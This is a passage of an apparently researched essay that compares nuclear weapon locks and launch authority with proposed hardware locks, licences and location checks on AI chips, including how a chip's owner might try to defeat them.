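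According to Pifer, Kyiv gave up the weapons once it had acceptable answers about who would guarantee its security, what it would get for the uranium, who would pay for the dismantling, and how and where the dismantling would happen. This fits well with what the Rada did. In November 1993 it ratified the START arms-reduction treaty but offered to eliminate only 36 per cent of the missiles and 42 per cent of the warheads until it got guarantees and compensation. It withdrew these conditions after the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine was bargaining with warheads it couldn't fire, so the lock evidently hadn't removed their value in a trade.

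Budjeryn gives more weight to international rules. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, she argues that the NPT was too comprehensive a regime for a new state to defy under heavy diplomatic pressure. Her earlier paper with Sinovets adds that most Ukrainian leaders didn't think in terms of deterrence. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who did, predicted in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine would keep its weapons "come what may". Members of the Rada asked for 70 more copies of his article and none of the rebuttal, but within a year their government had agreed to disarm.

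One document helps to choose between these explanations. In February 1993 the foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, sent Ukraine's leaders an analysis of their options, *Possible consequences of alternative approaches to implementation of Ukraine's nuclear policy* (Zlenko, 1993). He conceded that a nuclear Ukraine would be the world's third military power and would negotiate from strength. The drawbacks he listed include sanctions, perhaps a full blockade, an end to Russian maintenance and reactor fuel, and Russia and the West uniting against Ukraine. He also listed the facilities a nuclear state would need, from enrichment plants to a test range, but didn't mention the missing launch codes.

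The ministry wanted to disarm and chose its arguments accordingly, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody cared about the codes. The missile officers had raised launch control. But if the codes had been the decisive obstacle, they would have been the ministry's simplest argument for persuading a reluctant parliament. Budjeryn reached a similar view about the tactical weapons. She told her reviewers that even if those weapons had no PALs, this would probably have made little difference to the decision.

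The codes probably mattered most at the start. In 1992 Ukraine's new and angry government couldn't turn the warheads it had inherited into a usable force just by giving an order. It would have had to fund a programme for months or years while Russian and American intelligence watched. That gave Russia and the United States time to make giving up the weapons more attractive than keeping them. Russia serviced the warheads and supplied Ukraine's reactor fuel, and the United States could offer money and a normal relationship with the West. A code-holder without such leverage would have gained the same delay but might have been unable to use it.

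The Ukrainian case supports, at most, the claim that a lock can delay a possessor who has engineers, years to work, and no foreign guards in the way. It does not show whether the lock would have held against a determined attempt, because the Ukrainian government never ordered its engineers to try. If a lock works only while its secrets stay with the code-holder, Ukraine should have been able to defeat this one, since its own factories had helped to make it.

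## Has any nuclear state accepted a lock that could bind it?

Kravchuk wanted a blocking button that would have let Ukraine stop Russia from firing missiles for which Russia held the codes. Russia never agreed to it. Such a device would bind the state that holds the codes, and no nuclear state is known to have let a foreign country hold the key to one that covers its whole arsenal. Two states have shared a veto over a small part of their arsenals, and a few others may require a second official to agree before their leader can launch.

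### One person at the top

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The president or a military aide carries a laminated card known as the biscuit. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge, and the president uses the card to give the right response. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), the command centre then sends the missile crews the president's chosen option and the code that unlocks the missiles for it. The crews check the message against codes in their own safes and then launch.

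The card proves who is giving the order, and the unlock code lets the crews carry it out. Neither gives anyone a chance to refuse a bad order. Crews unlock the PALs inside silo and submarine missile warheads before fitting the warheads to the missiles, so those PALs don't prevent a launch.

The locks may not even limit the military to the strike the president chose. For a limited strike, the command centre can send a code that unlocks only certain missiles. But a president who feared losing contact during a war might also release a universal code, which would let the crews fire everything they had. Locking the missiles again would require someone to carry new codes from the National Security Agency to each base and submarine. Blair and colleagues estimate that this often takes a full day at a missile base, while some submarines might be days or weeks from port. So a president who ordered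 one strike and then wanted to stop might not be able to remove the crews' ability to launch another.

The president's sole authority over nuclear use is older than the locks. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his explicit approval. The government made presidential control a written policy in 1948, though no American statute names the person who may order nuclear use. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2019) explains in *NC3 Decision Making* that officials saw this control as a restraint. They expected generals to be more willing than civilians to use the bomb, and presidents did hold back more warlike advisers several times, into the 1960s. A lock under the president's control was enough if the main danger was the military.

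### Fisher's volunteer

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a lock that would make the president feel what the order meant. He worried that a president in a staff meeting could approve a war plan in jargon without thinking about the deaths. At the time, an officer followed the president with the codes in a case. Under Fisher's scheme, as Boing Boing (2015) summarises it, the codes would instead be inside the chest of a young volunteer carrying a butcher knife, and the president would have to use the knife to cut them out before starting a nuclear war.

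Fisher published the idea in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* notes that the existing system has no mechanism to make a president consider the moral weight of a launch. Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified and objected that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement: "He might never push the button." The passage is reproduced on a personal web page, siawyoung's *roger fisher on proxy murder*.

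Fisher's scheme wouldn't take any authority away from the president, who could still order the strike if he was willing to kill the volunteer. The Pentagon objected, as American commanders had to PALs, that a safeguard against a wrong order might also block a right one. But PALs could have blocked an order the president had already given, while Fisher's lock was meant to make the president hesitate before giving it.

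### Who would hold the second key?

Other proposals would give Congress or its leaders a real veto. In 1972 Congressman Ron Dellums introduced a resolution that would have required Congress's approval before a president used nuclear weapons first. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president should need approval from a majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders. A 2017 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have required a declaration of war expressly authorising a nuclear first strike.

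Some proposals would place the second key closer to the president. Wellerstein describes one by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, in which the first two officials in line to replace the president, usually the Vice President and the House Speaker, would have to consent to a launch. If nobody could reach them in time, the president could decide alone. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the Attorney General to confirm that the order was legal. A simpler proposal would give the Secretary of Defense a veto, which many people wrongly believe the office already has.

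Wellerstein sees a case for requiring Congress to authorise a nuclear first strike, because Congress is elected and shares the power to make war under the Constitution. But it would probably never agree in time, and he suspects that nobody behind the bills to require this expects Congress ever to authorise one. In practice, the bills would ban first use. A ban would leave gaps, because the president might be free to respond without any check to a terrorist nuclear attack or a single missile from a small state. A small group could decide faster than Congress, but its members would be more likely to think alike.

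Limiting the president is a different problem from limiting a missile crew. A lock that stops the crew from firing without orders takes away nothing it was entitled to, because the crew never had the right to decide on war. The president does have that right, and limiting it means giving part of it to someone else. The engineering would be fairly easy, since a second official could hold half a code, but it is much harder to agree on who that official should be.

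Wellerstein reviews the usual arguments for leaving the decision to one person. One is that there may be only minutes to respond to an attack. Another is that an enemy who knew two officials had to agree might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them, although letting one person decide in an emergency would reduce that danger. He thinks the argument from civilian control is weaker, because two civilians could share the decision. It does count against giving the second key to a general, who could then overrule an elected leader.

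Wellerstein thinks it's dangerous for any one person to have the authority to order a nuclear strike, and he points out that a two-person rule is standard everywhere else in the handling of nuclear weapons. No formal rule requires officers to refuse an obviously mad order, though many people assume they would. Wellerstein asks why there is no such rule if the country is relying on officers to refuse. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles in 1973, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Most bad orders wouldn't be obviously mad, since a president might make a terrible decision in a crisis, with encouragement from advisers.

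Some other states may apply such a rule at the top, though the public evidence is uncertain. According to the accounts Wellerstein collected, the French president has half of the codes to unlock the weapons, and a senior officer on the president's staff has the other half. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and at least two of them apparently have to authorise a strike. Israel may require authorisation from both the prime minister and the defence minister, with another minister stepping in when one person holds both posts. China apparently requires authorisation from the heads of two committees, but the same man heads both.

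If the French account is right, France has a lock that could stop its own president. It might block a sudden, irrational order, but a president who had time could replace the officer who refused. In all four countries, the second person serves the same state as the leader, so these arrangements may restrain a leader without giving a foreign government any say.

### American help with other states' locks

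The United States has also discussed safeguards with other nuclear powers. None of these discussions would have given Americans the codes, so they are a weaker test of whether a state would accept being bound than a foreign-held lock would be. But they do show how close a nuclear state would let foreigners come to its weapons.

The evidence is least clear for the Soviet Union. American officials began describing PALs in public in 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. Some accounts claim that Washington offered the technology in 1971 and that the Soviet Union then developed a similar system. That September the two governments signed an agreement in which each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, as it thought necessary. The agreement didn't provide for either side to supply the other with locks. Whatever the Americans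 offered, the Soviet Union kept its own codes, and if General Maslin was right, Russia's forces weren't fully equipped with PALs until 1993.

American help to France is better documented. In the 1970s the Nixon administration exchanged information with French experts on the safety and security of warheads. The French would describe what they were considering, and the Americans would tell them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, writes that the French apparently disclosed significant design information in the process. He doesn't mention any American lock going into a French weapon. France gave up some secrecy in return for advice, but its own engineers did the work and its government kept the codes.

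China asked the United States for help with locks in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons.

### Why Pakistan kept its distance

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, offered Pakistan help with nuclear security that year. *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (Khan, 2009) is an account by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who had directed arms control policy at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's arsenal. The division took no PALs. Khan writes that it accepted training but declined technology that it considered intrusive or likely to compromise secrets.

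The United States spent roughly $100 million on training and equipment for Pakistan, including intrusion detectors. Sandia trained about 200 Pakistanis. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division received the equipment, and the Americans didn't know where it ended up.

Pakistan couldn't simply have ordered PALs anyway. Khan explains that American law allows the government to share the technology only with the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and Pakistan isn't one of them. The Bush administration reportedly concluded that supplying the locks would violate both the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act. Lewis thinks a determined administration could have found a way round the law, as Nixon's did for France. Khan also objects that PALs might encourage a state to disperse its weapons, which would make them easier to use. PALs had helped the United States disperse its own weapons in Europe.

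Much of the public discussion concerned a possible "kill switch", a hidden function that would let Washington disable a Pakistani weapon. Chinese officials have since voiced a similar suspicion about American AI chips. Lewis suggests that Pakistani officials may have had a more ordinary worry about giving away secrets. To fit a lock deep inside a warhead, an engineer has to know how the warhead is built. Khan agrees that Pakistan would have had to reveal details of its designs. Khan also says that no country shares such secrets, but the French exchanges suggest that one did.

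The worry about secrets is harder to remove than the worry about a kill switch. Pakistan could in principle have inspected an American lock for hidden functions, or built one itself from American drawings. But even a lock with no hidden functions would have required the two sides to discuss the weapon around it. Pakistan also feared that the United States might try to seize its arsenal, and American press reports about plans to do so added to that fear. American help with security could therefore have made the weapons less secure. Lewis warns that if Pakistani officials thought the Americans had learned where the weapons were, they might feel pressed to put them on alert early in a crisis.

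Pakistan says it has its own locks. Samar Mubarakmand, one of its leading weapons scientists, said in a 2004 television interview that every warhead had a code lock. Luongo and Salik report in *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security* that General Khalid Kidwai, the head of the Strategic Plans Division, confirmed this publicly in 2006. Lewis doubts that these are PALs in the American sense. He thinks the published descriptions suggest a coded control in the aircraft's cockpit or the missile launcher, which someone who had the weapon might be able to bypass. If he's right, Pakistan's locks are weaker than American PALs, but no foreigner helped install them.

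Not everyone agrees that Pakistan did this alone. The Center for American Progress reports rumours from 2003 that the United States had supplied PALs, which Pakistan denied. A critical article published by the Arms Control Association, co-written by someone who had worked with the Strategic Plans Division, credits "U.S. tutoring and funds" for measures that include code locks. This is compatible with Khan's account if Americans taught Pakistanis how to run a security system and Pakistanis built the devices. Khan had reason to play down American involvement, but Lewis, an outsider, also concludes that the United States supplied no PALs.

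Pakistan was wary of foreign technology even though it would have held the codes itself. But American law blocked the transfer of a finished lock, so Pakistan never had to turn one down. It might have been more interested if one had been available on terms like those France got.

### Britain's trust in its officers

Britain didn't want coded locks even to restrain its own forces. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, urged the defence secretary to install PALs on British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest that its senior officers might disobey orders. Until Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, a crew could arm one by turning a key like that of a bicycle lock, with no code. The government relied instead on selecting crews carefully and forbidding anyone to be alone with a weapon.

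British missile submarines don't need a code from shore to fire, either. Each carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. If firing required a code kept in London, the captain couldn't carry out an order to retaliate after such an attack. American submarines have had coded controls since the late 1990s, so a lock at sea is feasible, but the United States has more places from which a surviving commander could send a code.

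Authority to order nuclear use is as concentrated in Britain as in the United States. The prime minister can give the order, and Wellerstein notes that British officials have taken care not to give the military a veto over it. The prime minister's control depends on obedience, and if a British captain decided to fire without orders, his crew would have to stop him. Britain evidently considered this a smaller risk than a lock blocking a real order.

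Britain agreed to let an American officer hold a key to missiles on British bases, even though it wouldn't put a coded lock on its own weapons.

### Two keys for Thor

From 1958 to 1963 Britain had 60 American-made Thor missiles. British crews operated them, but the warheads remained American property. The two governments had agreed that any launch would be a joint decision, and each missile needed two physical keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

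The United States and Britain did bind each other with this arrangement. Each gained a veto over the missiles, but neither gave up much, because neither could have used them alone anyway. American law didn't allow the government to hand over the warheads, so the United States needed a key to keep control of its own property. Britain didn't want missiles launched from its soil without its consent.

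The keys were also a fairly weak barrier. Thor had no tamper response to stop someone from taking the other officer's key, and on a British base the Americans would have been outnumbered. The alliance was mostly what kept each side from cheating. The two militaries could also change the routine without telling everyone concerned. According to a State Department memorandum of February 1961, the Pentagon wrote to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1960 about a significant change in procedures at the Thor sites. The State Department received a copy only at the end of January 1961, although it had been asking about custody partly because of publicity over Thor.

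### The argument over cruise missiles

When the United States prepared to base 160 cruise missiles in Britain in the early 1980s, opponents and some supporters of the plan wanted another dual key. The crews and warheads would both be American, so without its own key Britain would have no physical way to stop a launch. Margaret Thatcher's government relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision in light of the circumstances at the time.

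Ministers told Parliament that Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles, as it had taken over the Thors, but that they preferred to spend the money elsewhere. In May 1983 the two governments signed updated procedures for releasing American nuclear weapons based in Britain. The first missiles arrived in November without a British key.

The American government was apparently willing to accept a British lock on these missiles for a price, but the British decided that a promise was enough. A promise is cheaper than a key and causes no delay, but it depends on the Americans keeping their word in a war. NATO's other members also wanted a say in any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a formal veto might have made the threat to use them less believable, so the alliance deliberately kept its procedures vague.

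### A fleet with many vetoes

The most ambitious scheme for sharing control was the Multilateral Force, which American officials promoted in the early 1960s. They proposed 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles between them, with crews from several NATO countries. Mixed crews would have made it hard for any one country to take a ship for itself. The United States would have had a veto over firing, and in the main versions of the plan, the other major participants would have had one too.

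One purpose was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without weapons of its own. West Germany would have gained a veto over missiles it couldn't otherwise have had, much as Canada did with its American-armed Bomarcs. The United States would have given up the freedom to fire those 200 missiles alone. But it would have kept its bombers, Minuteman missiles and own Polaris submarines, so a German refusal would hardly have restrained it. France wanted no part in the scheme and Britain was unenthusiastic. President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964.

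### Which weapons stayed free?

| Arrangement | Who would have to agree | Weapons left free |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles, 1958–63 | The United States and Britain | American bombers and missiles under sole American control; British bombers with British bombs |
| British key for cruise missiles, not adopted | The United States and Britain | The rest of the American arsenal; British Polaris submarines |
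| Multilateral Force, never built | The United States and other major participants | American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines |

In each case, a state with its own nuclear weapons could still have used most of them if its partner refused. The same was true of the offer General Lopata remembered from 1994. It would have let Ukraine block the launch of missiles on its soil, but Russia would have kept thousands of other warheads whose use Ukraine could not block.

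Britain took care to keep this freedom. When Kennedy agreed in December 1962 to sell it Polaris missiles, Britain promised to assign them to NATO but reserved the right to use them alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. It put its own warheads on the missiles and held the means of firing them. Some British aircraft had also carried American bombs under American custody, but Britain replaced those bombs in its main bomber force as its own became available.

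The hardest case for the generalisation is the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which Harold Wilson's government proposed in 1964 as an alternative to the Multilateral Force. Britain would have committed its planned Polaris submarines, and the bombers it didn't need outside the NATO area, for as long as the alliance lasted. Britain and the United States would each have had a veto, and Britain would have reserved no right to use the committed weapons, which were most of its strategic force, alone. The plan suggests that a nuclear state might accept such a limit from a close ally, particularly if it already depended on that ally for its missiles. But the governments never built the force, and British crews would still have operated the submarines, so Britain didn't have to decide whether to put an effective lock on them.

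## How would a lock on an AI chip work, and could it hold against the chip's owner?

A company that buys AI chips owns them outright, keeps them in its own building for years, and may employ good engineers. American guards and the alliance backed up the PAL, but no foreign soldiers guard a company's chips, so a lock on a chip would have to resist the owner mostly on its own.

Engineers have proposed several designs, each relying on a secret. Where that secret is kept matters a great deal, because the owner can take a chip apart at leisure and then start on another.

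### An operating licence

A chip with an operating licence works only while it has current permission from a licensor, who might be the manufacturer or a regulator. The designs use digital signatures to give this permission, because the owner could write down an ordinary password and use it again next month, or on ten thousand other chips. The licensor creates two linked numbers called keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can check them but can't produce them, so the licensor can safely put the public key in a chip that a stranger will own.

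Renewing a licence takes four steps:

1. The chip generates a long random number that it hasn't used before and sends it out, usually through the owner.
2. If the licensor agrees to further use, it signs a permission for that particular number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the permission matches the number it has just generated.
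4. If both are right, the chip adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance and counts the allowance down as it works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

The secret is the private key, which never leaves the licensor, so the licensor is the code-holder. This follows a principle Bellovin drew from PALs, that the vital secret should stay out of the device. Because the chip doesn't contain the key, an owner who had mapped every circuit in it still couldn't write himself a licence. He could try to alter the chip so that it no longer checked for one, which is the equivalent of bypassing a PAL.

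The random number keeps the owner from reusing an old licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests a 128-bit number. Even after trillions of licences, the chance of a repeat would be negligible.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides such a scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count running time, energy, data moved to memory or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Clock cycles are easy to count and hard to fake, and they roughly track how much computing the chip has done. The throttle is the restriction that applies when the licence runs out. A scheme from RAND, an American research institute, would slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

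A licence that expires can stop a chip without anyone having to send an "off" signal when its owner misbehaves. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown place if the owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. An expiring licence is also an improvement on the American missile locks, which a president might not have been able to close again for a day or more once the crews had the codes.

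### Thousands of off-switches

If the licence runs in the chip's firmware, there may be only one check, and an owner who defeats it can use the whole chip. Petrie had proposed a firmware licence as the quickest kind to deploy, but his 2025 design tries to remove the single weak point by spreading thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip.

Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. Each block also does a small job that the rest of the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, and stops doing it when the allowance runs out. Broken parts anywhere on the chip would spoil the computation, so the owner would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual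 situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

That is true only if the blocks have to be beaten one at a time. If they all contain the same mistake, an owner who finds it may be able to use it on every block, so ten thousand blocks wouldn't be much better than one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing blocks that rely on different methods.

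Petrie puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari (2026), who surveys twenty proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 leaves little room for protection against physical attack. But blocks ten times as large would still use only 5 per cent of the chip's transistors, which a manufacturer would dislike but could probably manage.

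Most of these blocks would contain no secret, and the licensor would again keep the private key. Petrie would also include some blocks that don't use cryptography, in case someone eventually breaks the mathematics behind digital signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer. A trusted facility would give each of these blocks 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros), and the licensor would keep a copy. When the block needs a licence, it would pick 50 positions at random, and the licensor would have to supply the bits at those positions.

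Every licence reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes roughly 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the total. An owner who had recorded everything would then know about 25 of any 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25, which leaves about 34 million combinations. With a one-second delay on every try, testing them all would take about a year. The delay serves the same purpose as the limit on wrong tries in a PAL, but a few honest mistakes wouldn't destroy the device.

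In this variant, the chip does contain bits worth extracting. An owner who managed to extract them from one block could license that block for as long as he liked, but no others, because each block would have different bits.

The most valuable thing to steal is still the licensor's private key. A thief with it could license every chip that accepted it without touching the hardware. If the licensor lost every copy, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, or requiring several parties to sign together. Backups reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft, much as giving PAL codes to more headquarters did.

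### A sealed device that enforces rules

A licence controls how much a chip is used, but not whether it runs a weather forecast or a dangerous AI system. The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) device is meant to distinguish between such uses. The British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025.

The device has two main parts. One is a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the AI chip and applies rules. The other is a sealed enclosure around the processor and the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes as promising a version in which all data and instructions enter the AI chip through a component that the guarantee processor controls. This design applies Bellovin's advice to block the one path every authorised use has to take.

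Suppose the rule limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The owner sends the training job to a cluster of these devices. Each guarantee processor counts the work its own chip does. The processors then exchange their counts over encrypted connections, because the arithmetic on one chip doesn't show how large the whole job is. The processors can block the job if the total exceeds the limit, or sign a statement that the training stayed within it. The owner can show that statement to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing how the model works.

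This arrangement uses two kinds of secret key. Each device signs statements with its own private key, which sits inside the enclosure where nobody, including the owner, should be able to read it. Whoever sets the rules keeps a separate key outside the enclosure and uses it to authorise changes to them. The device could also require an update every few months and block the chip without one, which would make it work as an operating licence too.

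Because the signing key is in the owner's building, this design relies on the enclosure much more than the others do. An owner who copied the key could sign false statements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes a tamper response, like those in nuclear weapons, that would erase the key and, if the parties want, permanently disable the chip. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

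Tamper evidence would be cheaper, and whether it's enough depends on whether the owner fears getting caught. A company that cheats its own regulator has to hide it. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. Marks on an enclosure, surprise inspections and the risk of a whistleblower might deter a firm like that. But a government that openly leaves a treaty doesn't care whether an inspector finds a broken seal, so only a tamper response could stop it from using the chips.

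A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall that is supposed to keep people out. The enclosure also makes repairs difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to hardware faults. Sealing a whole rack of chips in one enclosure is easier than sealing each chip, but the more chips there are inside, the sooner one will fail, and opening the enclosure to replace it would defeat the purpose of sealing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips at the start.

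### Location verification

Location verification reports where a chip is but doesn't lock it. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal and reply together travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so if the signal went by fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Only the larger figure is certain, since an owner might arrange a faster connection than fibre. The chip is usually closer than either figure because its computing time and detours in the network use up some of the 10 milliseconds.

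For example, if a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away at its nearest point. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but this gains him nothing if the regulator assumes that slow chips are somewhere they aren't allowed to be. That policy would also put honest owners with poor connections under suspicion. Making a chip seem closer than it is would be harder, unless the owner could read the chip's private key. He could then put the key in another chip and leave that one in Singapore to answer the challenges. Like the FlexHEG design, this scheme therefore depends on keeping a secret inside the device from its owner.

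CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes a case in which location checks might have helped. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. With regular checks, somebody would have known within days, because the chips would have stopped responding or responded too slowly. The chips would still have worked in China unless the licensor had also refused to renew their operating licences.

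### What exists in 2026?

None of the complete locks is a product yet. Many of the parts are on sale, though usually for gentler purposes.

| Design | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paid licences that unlock processor features | On sale, for example as Intel On Demand |
| Location verification by software | Optional software, with a first rollout to customers reported |
| Operating licence for AI chips | Parts on sale, such as firmware signature checks; no complete system built for a hostile owner |
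| Sealed device with a rule-enforcing processor | Sealed security processors on sale; a partial prototype that measures an AI chip's power use; the full device on paper |
| Embedded off-switches | On paper |
| Gradual slowing in the chip's circuits | Simulated |

Location verification is the furthest along, because it can run as software on chips that people already own. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, said it was developing optional software for monitoring large groups of its chips. The software doesn't switch chips off. The Decoder reported that it estimates their location from network delay, and Wccftech reported that NVIDIA was starting to give it to customers.

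In April 2026 Ansari rated off-switches, FlexHEG devices and hardware licences for AI chips as needing research and development, the paper's category for technologies that are plausible but lack working prototypes. The power-measuring device in the table is a prototype of one way for a guarantee processor to observe a chip, and doesn't show that anyone can build a complete FlexHEG device.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton simulated an NVIDIA chip and found that restricting its fast on-chip memory could cut performance by up to 80 per cent on some AI tasks. The additional circuits would be tiny. A licensor could use something like this to slow a chip instead of stopping it. But the researchers were mainly worried about a misbehaving AI system, and they assumed that nobody could alter the chip's hardware. Their results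 are therefore little evidence of how such a throttle would hold up against a hostile owner, who would try to alter the hardware.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that adequate hardware security would take the leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop. It proposed doing this in stages. Exported chips would first get a licence in firmware, later chips would show whether someone had tampered with them, and full tamper-proofing would come last. Each stage would be usable on its own, as long as nobody relied on the early ones against a serious opponent.

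Even a finished design would take years to matter, because the chips already in data centres wouldn't have the lock. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get the changes into all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for the most advanced AI work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start in earnest. If they had started in October 2026, that would mean between the middle of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. The wait would be longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly, since the old ones would stay useful for longer.

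They had hoped for large-scale deployment of the devices by 2027, in time for the data centres companies planned to build by 2030. Adding the device to existing chips would be faster, but an owner might find it easier to separate from the chip.

### How is a chip different from a warhead?

Time is the owner's biggest advantage. An early PAL could be good enough if it held until American guards came back. But an owner who has bought a chip keeps it for its whole working life, and nobody will come to take it back. Among the nuclear cases, only Ukraine had anything like that much time, since it had its warheads for about 54 months.

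The owner can also practise breaking the lock, unlike a thief with a single bomb, who would be left with a wreck if a failed attempt set off the tamper response. A company with 16,000 chips at $30,000 each could ruin a hundred of them for $3 million, out of a stock worth $480 million, and everything it learned would apply to the rest. It can also watch the lock working correctly every day.

The government keeps the design of PALs classified, but it can't rely on secrecy for chip locks, because chipmakers sell them to the people they are meant to restrain. The FlexHEG reports go further and propose making the whole design public, so that governments can check it for hidden functions. A chip lock therefore has to hold against someone who knows exactly how it works, as the best PALs supposedly would.

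Other differences between warheads and AI chips help the chip's lock. Anyone who gets past the lock on one warhead has a nuclear weapon, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so the owner needs a method that works on chip after chip. The method also has to leave the chips reliable enough to run together, when even undamaged chips break down often enough to interrupt a training run several times a day. And while a PAL has to fail only once for the bomb to be used, a chip's lock can keep checking for permission throughout a training run that lasts for weeks.

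A lock that closes by mistake is less dangerous on a chip. If a PAL jams in a war, a president may lose a weapon he has ordered someone to use. If a licence fails to arrive, the owner loses money and can go back to work when the next one comes. Designers can therefore make a chip lock stricter than commanders would tolerate on a bomb. (This wouldn't be true of chips that a hospital or an army depended on from minute to minute.)

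But there are far more AI chips than nuclear weapons, and any of them could malfunction. If each chip's tamper sensor gave a false alarm only once in a thousand years of use, and destroyed the chip when it did, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about a hundred a year, worth $3 million. And if the licensor's system broke down, every chip might stop at the same time. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, to leave time to restore the connection or, if necessary, carry new licences to the building on a storage device. Longer licences make disruption less likely for an honest owner, but they also let a thief use the chips for longer before they stop.

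### What would it cost to break?

Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in commercial secure hardware, whose makers generally don't claim it will resist sophisticated physical attack. However, according to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, had the highest American security rating for sealed cryptographic equipment, and nobody had publicly broken them. But their makers publish little about how they work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break even the best current enclosures, though they say they can't estimate the cost per device.

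The work needed to defeat the lock on each device matters more for chips than it did for warheads. An attacker has to develop a method once, then carry it out on every device. A warhead thief needs only one success, so most of his effort goes into developing the method. A chip owner can use the same method on thousands of chips, so the work on each chip makes up more of the total.

Suppose that developing a way to unlock the chips costs $50 million, that applying it costs $2,000 a chip, and that an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the owner, who already has the locked ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

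| Chips unlocked | Development cost per chip | Work on each chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| 2,400 | $20,833 | $2,000 | $22,833 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $40,000 | $40,500 |

The attack loses money for an owner with 1,000 chips and breaks even at about 1,800. It would have been narrowly profitable for the man who smuggled 2,400 chips through Malaysia. With 100,000 chips, it costs $2,500 per chip, far less than the $30,000 each chip is worth. But if the work on each chip costs $40,000, the attack loses money no matter how many chips the owner has.

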